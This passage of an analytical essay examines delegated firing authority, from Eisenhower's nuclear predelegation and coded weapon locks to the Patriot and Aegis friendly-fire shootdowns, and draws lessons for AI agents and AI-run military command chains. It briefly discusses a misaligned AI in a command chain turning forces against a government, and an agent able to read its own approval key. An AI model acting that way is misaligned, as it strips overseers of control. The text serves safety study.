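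Nobody used the advance permissions, because the attacks they were meant for never came. So the records cannot show whether commanders would have recognised a real attack, or what a frightened general would have done about an ambiguous one. Burr says Eisenhower had great confidence in his commanders, but they never faced such a decision during the Cold War. The archives are better evidence of what presidents and their advisers feared and how they changed the wording of the instructions in response. However, the government has blacked out whole pages of the instructions, and anything that Johnson or his successors approved after March 1964 was still secret when the National Security Archive published the first documents in 1998. The researcher Bruce Blair concluded from other evidence that predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s.

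### Locks that needed a code

Nuclear weapons are supposed to work whenever the proper authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Peter Feaver, a political scientist, named the conflict between these requirements the always/never dilemma. Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee that deterrence requires high assurance that a country can always carry out a credible nuclear strike, and that fixing one part of the system may cause trouble elsewhere. Advance permission helps with "always" because killing the President no longer prevents retaliation, but it also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war by mistake.

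Narang (2020) distinguishes *assertive* command systems, which keep control at the top, from *delegative* ones, which pass it down. Some countries may move from one to the other as a crisis develops, which changes the risk of accidental or unauthorised use.

Eisenhower's instructions limited what commanders were allowed to do with weapons their forces already held. In March 1956 the Department of Defense (1956) had assured him that moving weapons into military custody did not "imply authority to use the weapons". An officer with a working weapon could still fire it without authority. *Permissive action links* dealt with this by locking the weapon until someone entered a code.

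Kennedy and Bundy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until plans for these locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those in American hands. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described the first designs in a memorandum attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). Longer-range missiles and many bombs would have an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some other bombs would have a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. For Nike-Hercules and other short-range missiles, crews would keep the arming plug in a safe designed to destroy it if anyone forced the door.

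Wiesner thought the locks would probably stop a lone psychotic and would deter unauthorised use by troops in a crisis or in battle. They could not fully protect a weapon that an organised group or a foreign power had seized.

The protection also depended on who held the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it, including the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer had the code, the weapon was as ready to fire as it had been without a lock, and no better protected from him. If only the President had it, nobody could use the weapon after his death, even with advance permission. Engineers who put an approval lock on an AI agent face a similar choice. If the agent can read the approval key, the lock does little to restrain it.

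Kennedy's order did not cover air-defence weapons based in the United States, although commanders had the most freedom to fire those. In August 1963 the Pentagon put off a decision on Minuteman, a long-range missile, until it had a feasibility report, according to Rizzuto's *Permissive link for Minuteman*.

### A single point of failure at the top

Eisenhower and Kennedy worried about officers who might act without the President. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) worries instead about armed forces in which nobody below the top can refuse an order.

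Armies turn a broad order, such as capturing an island, into thousands of smaller ones as it passes down the ranks. Officers are expected to obey, but they can question a bad order, delay it, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. They may therefore stop a hacked, treasonous or mistaken order partway down. Torges argues that perfectly obedient AI systems would remove this protection. Autonomous drones directed from one crewed aircraft already replace human wingmen who could have refused. If armed forces keep automating higher ranks, one person at the top might control everything below. An outside hacker could then seize the whole force, an insider could use it for a coup, or a misaligned AI system in the chain could turn it against the government. Torges expects competition between countries to push them towards this kind of automation.

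If Torges is right, limiting the depth of the chain would do little to solve the problem. Ten obedient systems in a row would be no safer than one. The number of people or systems that can refuse, and how much of the force each one controls, would matter more.

Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command. *Integrity of command* means that forces act only on genuine orders, for instance by checking a cryptographic signature. *Containment* means limiting how much of the force any one person or system can reach, and avoiding any weakness shared by the whole force. *Soundness of command* means checking the order itself, either by requiring more than one party to commit the force or by letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

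The nuclear comparison is most useful for integrity. Eisenhower wanted proof that an attack was real, and the coded locks made a false order harder to carry out. But permission to fire a nuclear weapon is close to a yes or a no, whereas a chain of AI systems would rewrite an order at every level. A signature could prove that a general had ordered the drones to suppress the enemy's air defences, but not that the building one drone then chose to attack was part of those defences. It also would not stop a general who was authorised to sign the order and was planning a coup.

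Containing a failure is harder with AI-controlled drones than with nuclear air-defence weapons. Wiesner considered giving different weapons different codes, so that one stolen code would not unlock them all. One officer's breakdown also doesn't make officers in every other unit break down. But thousands of drones running the same AI model could all share a flaw, which separate codes would not fix. Armed forces would probably need several different models, which would cost more and make the drones harder to coordinate.

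Torges thinks that leaders have good reason to adopt integrity and containment, because both protect the leaders' control. The history of the locks suggests that adoption could still take time. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear weapons, had recommended electronic locks, but then worried that the government might fit them to every weapon before anyone had experience using them. A lock gives a president more control, but the unit waiting for the code bears the risk that it never arrives.

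American nuclear command offers the least help with soundness. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* points out that the President alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. The law doesn't require anyone else to agree. The remaining check is that people further down the chain might refuse an illegal order, and Torges expects automation to remove that check. Engineers could try to build AI systems that also refuse illegal orders, but the systems would have to judge legality well, often with poor information. Torges also expects commanders to resist such systems, since they would usually have to approve a limit on their own power.

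## What investigators found about the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, the crews of the US Army's Patriot batteries used the authority their commanders had given them, whereas no American commander ever used Eisenhower's advance permission to fire nuclear weapons. Of the eleven engagements US units carried out, nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

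Patriot units were deployed in that war to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. In both shootdowns, a battery fired because its computer had reported a missile.

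### A mode inherited from Safeguard

Patriot uses approval control in semi-automatic mode and veto control in automatic mode. An engineer at the main contractor once told Hawley that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, a ballistic missile defence system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s.

Safeguard needed a person's permission to start, after which its computer would run most of the battle. Hawley considers that a reasonable design for a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where no friendly pilots fly and a wasted interceptor would hardly have mattered. Patriot works much lower, in crowded airspace, where its computer has far more chances to misidentify an object.

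Hawley's main criticism is that automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing. It has few "decision leverage points", places in the sequence where a person can influence what the system does next. The crew can stop an engagement or abort a missile in flight, but only after the computer has classified the target. He also calls the logic brittle, meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous cases poorly, so the operators have to deal with them if they have the time and skill.

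When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode. The mode existed because Safeguard's logic was available and because a Cold War emergency might require it. The Army later assigned Patriot to also defend against short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to handle each step. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and the Army was confident in it afterward despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley warned of trouble in an unpublished paper in 1992. The Army then cut training and assigned less experienced people to its crews.

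Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, describes developers and users handing authority to the computer "by degrees" as upgrades accumulated over 25 years. Nobody seems to have made a single large decision to do so.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

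An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, and a land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's Patriot units. A battalion headquarters was the next level down, followed by the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. They therefore had a poor picture of what else was in the air.

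The Patriot battery's computer recognised hostile missiles by how they flew and by their failure to answer an electronic challenge. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world. The Tornado's descent fitted those criteria, and the aircraft didn't answer the battery's encrypted challenge. The battery's crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, and the self-defence rules allowed them to fire.

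The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it, perhaps because of its weak communications link to the battalion. The board thought the missing code made the accident more likely. But loading the code would not have helped if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

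The Ministry of Defence says that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited. Hawley puts the time at under ten seconds. Neither explains how they measured it. The crew might have had time to ask the neighbouring battery about the track if they had a minute, but ten seconds is barely enough to read the display.

In the British account, the crew launched the missile, so a person apparently approved the shot, but Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. The mode setting may have mattered less than the crews' training, which taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. An operator who approves whatever the computer reports provides little check on it, and Hawley calls an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

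The crew also stayed within their authority, because they had permission to fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence and the computer had labelled the Tornado as one. A safeguard that only checked whether they had permission to fire at a target with that label would have allowed the shot. Whoever wrote the classification criteria had, in effect, helped to decide what the battery could shoot at.

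### The F/A-18

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 south of Najaf. The pilot took it for an enemy radar and fired at it, damaging the equipment but hurting nobody. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* reports that the crew had left the battery running automatically while they took cover, which would mean nobody was at the controls to use the veto.

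After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had wanted a "second look" before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could select a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. This restored a form of approval control, but the approval was now an order to ready a launcher.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened next, based on a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the battalion's command post, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the same track and concluded that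 the missile was aimed at the battery. The matching reports left everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". But the batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

The battalion's tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. When the first launcher became ready, it fired.

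Other accounts disagree about what the command post ordered. The Washington Post reported that it ordered the launch of two missiles. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news story from NBC News Clone, quotes the summary's statement that the command post "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which fits Hawley's version better. It also quotes a finding that soldiers broke the procedures for obtaining that status, but the summary does not explain how. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, gives a similar sequence and writes that the order "cocked the gun". Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had travelled with the battery but left before the shooting, and he relied on Army sources.

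The table shows who appears to have held the decision at each level. Hawley directly states the tactical director's belief, and the rest is inferred from the accounts.

| Level | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior air command | Had left self-defence to the battery under standing rules | Had left the battalion free to fire without asking |
| Battalion | Had no direct link to the battery and no known part in the decision | Thought it was preparing to fire and still had the decision to make |
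| Battery crew | Thought they were making the decision | Had an order from above, and equipment that needed no further decision from them |
| Computer | Supplied the classification on which the crew acted | Supplied the classification and fired once a launcher was ready |

On 2 April a setting in the batteries merged commit authority with engagement authority, so an order to prepare became an order to fire. The shop owner in the earlier example would make the same mistake if she told her agents to "get the refund ready" while the payment agent was set to send anything marked ready. A designer could prevent this by ensuring that no instruction to prepare an action can complete it, whatever the settings further down the chain.

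It is also uncertain what the battery was shooting at. According to Central Command, operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley believes that interference between radars created a track where there was no object. In his account, the interceptor flew towards the false track and switched on its seeker to search for a missile, but the seeker detected the F/A-18 instead. If he is right, a better transponder might not have saved White, because nobody had aimed at his aircraft.

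### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the war, and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board put the ratio at about 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile. When real targets are that rare, even a very accurate system can be wrong in a large share of its shots.

If a system mistakenly engaged about 1 in 4,600 friendly sorties (9 ÷ 41,000), it would be expected to make nine mistaken engagements over the 41,000 sorties, as many as the nine correct ones. Half of its engagements would then be against its own side, even though it handled 99.98% of friendly sorties correctly.

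Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or 1 in 20,500, but those two made up 18% of the eleven US engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles into the same air traffic and Patriot had engaged them all, the same error rate would still have produced about two mistakes, but only 0.2% of the engagements would have been fratricides. Using the same system could therefore be reckless in one war and acceptable in another. Likewise, if only nine payments in 41,000 are fraudulent, an AI agent that rarely blocks a legitimate payment can still be wrong in a large share of the blocks it makes.

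These rates are rough. Many sorties never came near a Patriot radar, while several batteries may have tracked the same aircraft at once. The Defense Science Board thinks there were millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. The rates also rest on only two events. If each engagement had the same independent chance of being a mistake, two mistakes out of eleven would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52% (95% confidence interval).

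A mistaken classification does not always lead to a mistaken shot. Riggs reports that the radars showed hundreds of false missile tracks. If so, the computer was wrong much more often than 1 time in 20,500, but almost none of those errors led to a launch. Some tracks probably disappeared on their own, and crews caught some of the mistakes.

### What the inquiries blamed

Central Command's investigators attributed the misidentification of the Tornado to its failed transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They found no negligence and concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" within the rules.

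The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it criticised the rules. It listed eight contributory factors, including the transponder, the broad classification criteria, the self-defence rules, the training, the battery's isolation and the route planners had given the aircraft. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The board did not rank the factors, so its findings do not show which change would have helped most. Most of the published recommendations concerned things Britain could change, such as the Tornado's cockpit warning. British liaison officers had to follow up matters on the American side.

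The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's performance across the whole war and found three shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defence systems did not share a common picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control.

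Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory how the Army had got into a position where such accidents were almost inevitable. The team read the boards' reports, interviewed people and watched crews train. Hawley says the causal chain began with "undisciplined automation", meaning that designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators without checking whether people could do it. Earlier tests had revealed classification errors, but the Army did not use that knowledge in training.

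Hawley quotes an Army board that judged the training standard for Patriot crews too low for so deadly a weapon. The British board considered the crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but complained that the training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms. Both boards can be right if the crew had met the Army's standard and that standard was too low.

In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) re-examined the Tornado case using the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's method, which involves identifying what each level of an organisation was supposed to prevent and what information it had. McCarthy found that the battery relied on the encrypted challenge as its only means of identification, and that the Tornado's crew had no way of knowing their transponder had failed. Procedures existed for flying home without a working transponder,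 but the crew could not use them without knowing about the fault.

The inquiries agree that the battery lacked information and the crew trusted the computer too much. It is less clear that giving operators more control would solve the problem. In 2007 Hawley supported the idea, provided the Army also improved its training. By 2017 he doubted that people could supervise such a system reliably.

A 2006 test of new Patriot software gives him some support. The Army had added a coordination centre at battalion level, which might take over firing decisions from the two people in each battery's control van. Hawley reports that simulated fratricides, and the conditions that produce them, were still "all-too-frequent". He also found that the test unit had been poorly trained, so the result does not show how a well-prepared crew would have performed.

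The authorities also disagreed about responsibility for the F/A-18 shootdown. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he could have stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight. White's father said the missiles hit less than ten seconds after the pilot saw them launch, which left the director very little time to realise what his order had done and stop the engagement. Central Command later told the Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

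### Mistakes that crews caught

Investigators had to explain a crashed aircraft in each fatal case. They had much less reason to study the times when a crew held fire, although those would show how well human supervision worked.

Riggs describes several occasions when Patriot crews tracked apparent missiles but did not fire. Before the invasion, he was in the battalion's operations centre in Kuwait when soldiers were following what looked like an incoming missile. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot!" The soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. On the night White died, the screen at another battery, about 100 miles to the south, switched from showing his leader's aircraft as an aircraft to showing it as a missile. The battery's officers had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to examine the flight data. The next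 day, fifteen missiles appeared at once on the screen of the battery that had shot White down, after it had lost contact with its battalion. It had authority to fire but did not, because its officers no longer trusted the system.

In each case, people caught the computer's error. They were helped by having time, someone with technical knowledge, or a recent disaster that had destroyed their trust in the screen. An army can arrange for the first two. It is unknown how often crews caught such errors across the whole war, because there is no count of the false alarms they rejected.

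Even the fatal cases are hard to reconstruct. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working on the night of the F/A-18 shootdown, so investigators had to rely heavily on what people remembered. The full reports of the Army's boards and the Defense Science Board were classified, so outsiders have only summaries and short quotations to work from. Hawley had read the Army boards' reports, but he had also been warning against automatic mode since 1992.

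Accident reports also cannot show whether people would have done better without the automation. Abraham's *Iran war* recounts how US fighter pilots mistakenly shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994. Early findings suggest that another American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. A fair comparison would need error rates for human and automatic control under similar traffic and threats, and nobody could run that trial in a war.

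### Taking the authority back

In April 2003, Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said Patriot crews needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement" if they could not tell a missile from an aircraft (Los Angeles Times, *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*).

Hawley reports that after the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew all their engagement authority, even for self-defence. They could fire only when Air Force controllers specifically authorised it. This was unusually severe, given the standing right of self-defence.

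Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request and receive permission to fire. In Hawley's view, the order took Patriot out of the fight. The units fired no more missiles during the invasion, and by luck no more Iraqi missiles came, so the order did no visible harm. If the Air Force had issued it on the first day, some of the nine missiles that Patriot engaged might have landed.

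The accounts of the order are not fully consistent. Riggs says the battery that saw fifteen false missiles on 3 April still had authority to fire. The order may not have reached it, or authority may have been withdrawn later or less completely than Hawley remembers. The National Interest's *Fact* describes a milder response, in which commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic mode and told pilots to use the unencrypted identification code, which was more reliable.

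The Air Force's remedy shortened the chain by taking the decision to fire away from the battery and its computer and giving it to controllers who should have had a better view of the air. It did nothing to correct the false tracks, and it applied the same restriction to every target. Waiting for permission to fire at the suspected anti-radiation missile over Kuwait might have saved the Tornado, but permission to fire at a ballistic missile could arrive too late.

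Other remedies would not have slowed an engagement. The British board wanted classification criteria that matched the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Defense Science Board suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. A leaked Army briefing showed that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Better criteria, safe corridors and shared reports of false tracks all reduce the number of wrong targets that reach a crew, whoever has the authority to fire. But planners have to prepare them in advance, so they take longer to introduce than withdrawing authority, which a commander can do overnight.

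Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. The Army had also increased oversight of firing decisions and begun to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### The case for automatic fire

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or casualties. Army commanders said the first interception had protected 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. Intelligence officers had warned that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical or biological weapons, so crews had reason to fear firing too late.

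The Army's claim of a perfect record needs some qualification, because Patriot's record is good for the missiles it engaged but less certain for the rest. In *Patriot Hype Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group, calls the claim "at best, a wild twisting of the facts", because the Army had documented 23 Iraqi launches. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that, according to a Central Command spokesperson, Patriot units deliberately did not fire at six missiles because of where they were going to land. But the association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* points out that the Army did not fully account for several others.

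Hawley accepts that some attacks require a high level of automation. In a saturation attack, for example, an enemy fires so many ballistic missiles that operators who insist on judging each one are overwhelmed. An operator who trusts the system too little can then do as much harm as one who trusts it too much. But Hawley objects to using a mode designed for that situation in a war where nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

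The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve simultaneous missile and aircraft attacks, which make it harder to choose a mode. A commander could allow automatic fire against ballistic missiles and require approval for all other targets, but this works only if something other than the firing system checks the target's type before launch. The batteries were already in automatic mode for ballistic missiles on the night of 2 April, and dividing authority this way failed because the computer had misclassified a false track as a ballistic missile.

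## What investigators found about shootdowns by two US Navy cruisers

In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Their computer had tracked the plane correctly, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had believed a computer that was wrong. In December 2024 another cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, fired at two American fighters and hit one. Both ships used Aegis, the Navy's system for tracking aircraft and missiles and directing fire at them.

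### What Aegis does and what it leaves to people

The fullest account of the first case is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's findings and comments by two officers senior to him: General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

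Aegis detects objects at long range, tracks many of them at once, calculates their course, speed and altitude, and automatically sends the tracks to other ships. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. The crew of the *Vincennes* did that themselves, and an operator labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" by default as soon as it left the Iranian coast.

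The ship's long-range missiles were under approval control. An air-warfare officer confirmed the order, the missile supervisor pressed a button to authorise firing, and the captain turned a key. One of the close-in guns, the last defence against a missile, was in automatic mode but had a "hold fire" on it.

Between officers, the Navy often uses *command by negation*. A subordinate runs part of the battle and reports on it, and the superior intervenes only to stop or change something. This is veto control with a person as the delegate. Crist noted that under this arrangement, Captain Will Rogers of the *Vincennes* depended heavily on his officers' reports because he did not normally read his own console. A superior's silence is also hard to interpret, since it may mean that the superior agrees, is busy or never heard the report.

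### Who held authority on the *Vincennes*

Rear Admiral Anthony Less commanded the US task force in the Persian Gulf from a ship in Bahrain, and Rogers coordinated the task force's air defence. After an Iraqi aircraft hit an American frigate, USS *Stark*, in 1987, the United States made clear to its captains that they could act against hostile intent without waiting for the first shot. Rogers therefore probably did not need Less's permission to fire at an attacking aircraft.

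Authority passed down a short chain, but information went through more people on its way up. An identification supervisor queried the aircraft's transponder. A tactical information coordinator read distances and altitudes aloud over an internal voice net. The senior air-warfare officer, who sat beside Rogers, used these reports to advise him.

The officer in charge of the ship's own air-defence team should have provided another check. But Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer from that post to the seat beside him, and the replacement had not finished qualifying. According to Fogarty, the coordinator thought the replacement was weak and began to take the lead himself.

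The crew were also fighting Iranian gunboats, one group of which had fired at the ship's helicopter. One of the *Vincennes*'s two main guns jammed. The crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the control room.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and military aircraft. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there. The table compares the ship's recorded data with what the crew said, with distances in nautical miles.

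| Distance from ship | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 34 miles | 6,160 feet and climbing, with a civilian transponder code | A military transponder code and a "possible F-14" |
| 20 miles | About 10,000 feet and climbing | An F-14 that was ignoring warnings |
| 15 to 12 miles | Above 11,000 feet and climbing | An aircraft losing height and gaining speed |
| 10 miles, at launch | 12,950 feet and climbing, at 385 knots | 7,800 feet and descending, at 445 knots (in a report sent afterwards) |

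The military code probably came from an aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The identification supervisor's equipment queried transponders at a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the target moved. He left it set to the airfield for almost 90 seconds, on a day when the atmosphere was carrying radio signals unusually far. The supervisor, not Aegis, attached the code to the airliner and announced an F-14 to the control room.

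Nobody fully explained why the coordinator wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending. His console showed the height rising, so he could not have been reading it correctly. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have confused height with distance, which was falling. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what they already believe. Aegis did record a height of 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreck was falling towards the sea.

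The large screens in front of Rogers could not show changes in altitude. The senior air-warfare officer had a small display in front of him that could, but he did not check it. He told investigators that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. The Patriot crews had the opposite problem, because they needed to doubt their screens.

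Some contrary evidence did reach Rogers. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, his air-warfare officer asked to fire, but Rogers held off because the ship had detected no radar signals of the kind an F-14 might emit. He gave the order to fire when the aircraft was about ten miles away.

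### How the crew used seven minutes

Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the airliner and the decision to fire. By Fogarty's estimate, Rogers, who had the authority to fire, knew of a possible threat for only the last three minutes and 40 seconds, so nearly half the time had passed before he knew he had a decision to make. Some of that delay was unavoidable, since a crew can tell little about an aircraft that has just left the runway. Crist estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision.

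When the aircraft was 28 miles away, the ship's crew told Less that an F-14 was approaching and asked him to agree to engage it at 20 miles. Less agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. He then had roughly three minutes to change his mind, far longer than the Patriot crews had. But he had no usable live data link, so he could not check anything the crew told him, and his approval added no information to the decision.

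Asking for it also occupied the senior air-warfare officer, who kept Less informed by radio when he was supposed to be assessing the aircraft. Fogarty found that the radio work hampered his assessment and recommended giving that work to someone else.

The warnings were also a poor test of whether the aircraft was hostile, yet the crew treated the lack of a reply as a sign that it was. The pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the international distress frequency, and the messages did not make clear which aircraft they were for. One was addressed to an "Iranian F-14", so an airline pilot who heard it would have had no reason to answer.

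About 18 miles away, the captain of the frigate USS *Sides* saw the same aircraft at 11,000 feet, judged it no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. Two of his crew had decided it was a pilgrim flight, but the ship's tactical officer did not recall hearing them, and their view does not seem to have reached Rogers. *Sides* had come under Rogers's tactical control about three minutes before he fired, so the better judgement was available within his own command. The comparison is not quite fair to him, because *Sides* was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not flying towards it.

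### Judging the crew, and judging the inquiry

Fogarty found no negligence and recommended no discipline. Crist agreed that Rogers had decided correctly on the facts available to him, but censured the senior air-warfare officer for passing on reports he had not checked. On Crowe's advice, the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn.

Crist and Crowe also disagreed about what had caused the decision to fire. Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, and argued that even the F-14 label had made little difference, because without it the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would still have had to treat it as a threat. If Crowe is right, the default assumption of hostility mattered more than any one operator's mistake, because the crew needed proof that the aircraft was harmless and had very little time to find it.

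Recent experience may have made the default seem reasonable. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the task force challenged aircraft 150 times. Of those challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But in one week of July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area that Oman's controllers handled.

The first public account of the shootdown was badly wrong. Crowe announced that the airliner was diving outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted this with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing inside the corridor. ADST, a collection of oral histories by American diplomats, includes the recollections of John Buche, then at the State Department, under the words "full damage-control mode".

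Both the crew and the displays were at fault, because the main screens left out the fact that could most easily have corrected the crew. When parts of the report leaked, Time wrote that the blame had fallen on the men and not the machines, but Crowe himself asked for better displays. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Secretary of Defense promised to modify the displays and to give Aegis operators psychological tests.

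The inquiry was not independent of the chain of command it examined. Fogarty worked on Crist's staff, and Crist's command oversaw Less's task force. Fogarty also lacked the airliner's flight recorder, which Iran would have had to supply. He found that Rogers followed the rules of engagement, but outsiders cannot fully check this because the published report omits most of those rules.

"Sea of Lies", a 1992 *Newsweek* investigation by John Barry and Roger Charles, reported that the *Vincennes* had been inside Iranian territorial waters, although the crew's radio warnings had described the ship as operating in international waters. If so, the crew was short of time partly because of an earlier decision to pursue the gunboats. The investigation is included in U.S. Deadly Events' list of sources on the disaster, *1988 — July 3, USS Vincennes missile cruiser shoots down Iran Air 655*. A 1992 thesis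 held by The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, looks for the causes in organisation and context, whereas earlier studies had concentrated on stress.

### The *Gettysburg* and two returning fighters

In December 2024 the *Gettysburg* was responsible for the air defense of the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* and its strike group in the Red Sea. On the night of 21 December the group struck Houthi forces in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. As the carrier's aircraft returned to land, the *Gettysburg* fired missiles at two F/A-18s. The crew of the first jet ejected and survived, and the missile fired at the second missed by about 100 feet.

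The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, poor cohesion within the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates did not press their concerns hard enough. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). Too few refuelling ships were available, which cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days. The *Gettysburg*'s officers also took no part in planning that night's strike, and the watch team did not understand when or how the aircraft would return.

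Much of the equipment that might have corrected them was unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes weeks of trouble with Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, and with the system that identifies friendly aircraft. The crew had to reduce radar coverage for a helicopter landing on the cruiser until shortly before they fired. A radar aircraft overhead also had faults.

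The crew thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, so they saw the two fighters as unknown contacts and mistook them for cruise missiles. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had just taken over and did not know the identification system was faulty. The outgoing watch had not warned them when it handed over its authority. Officers can follow the correct procedure for handing over authority and still omit information needed to use it safely.

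Asking another Aegis ship might not have helped much. A Navy officer told reporters that the identification fault existed across the fleet, so a second ship could have been wrong for the same reason, as the two Patriot batteries were. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

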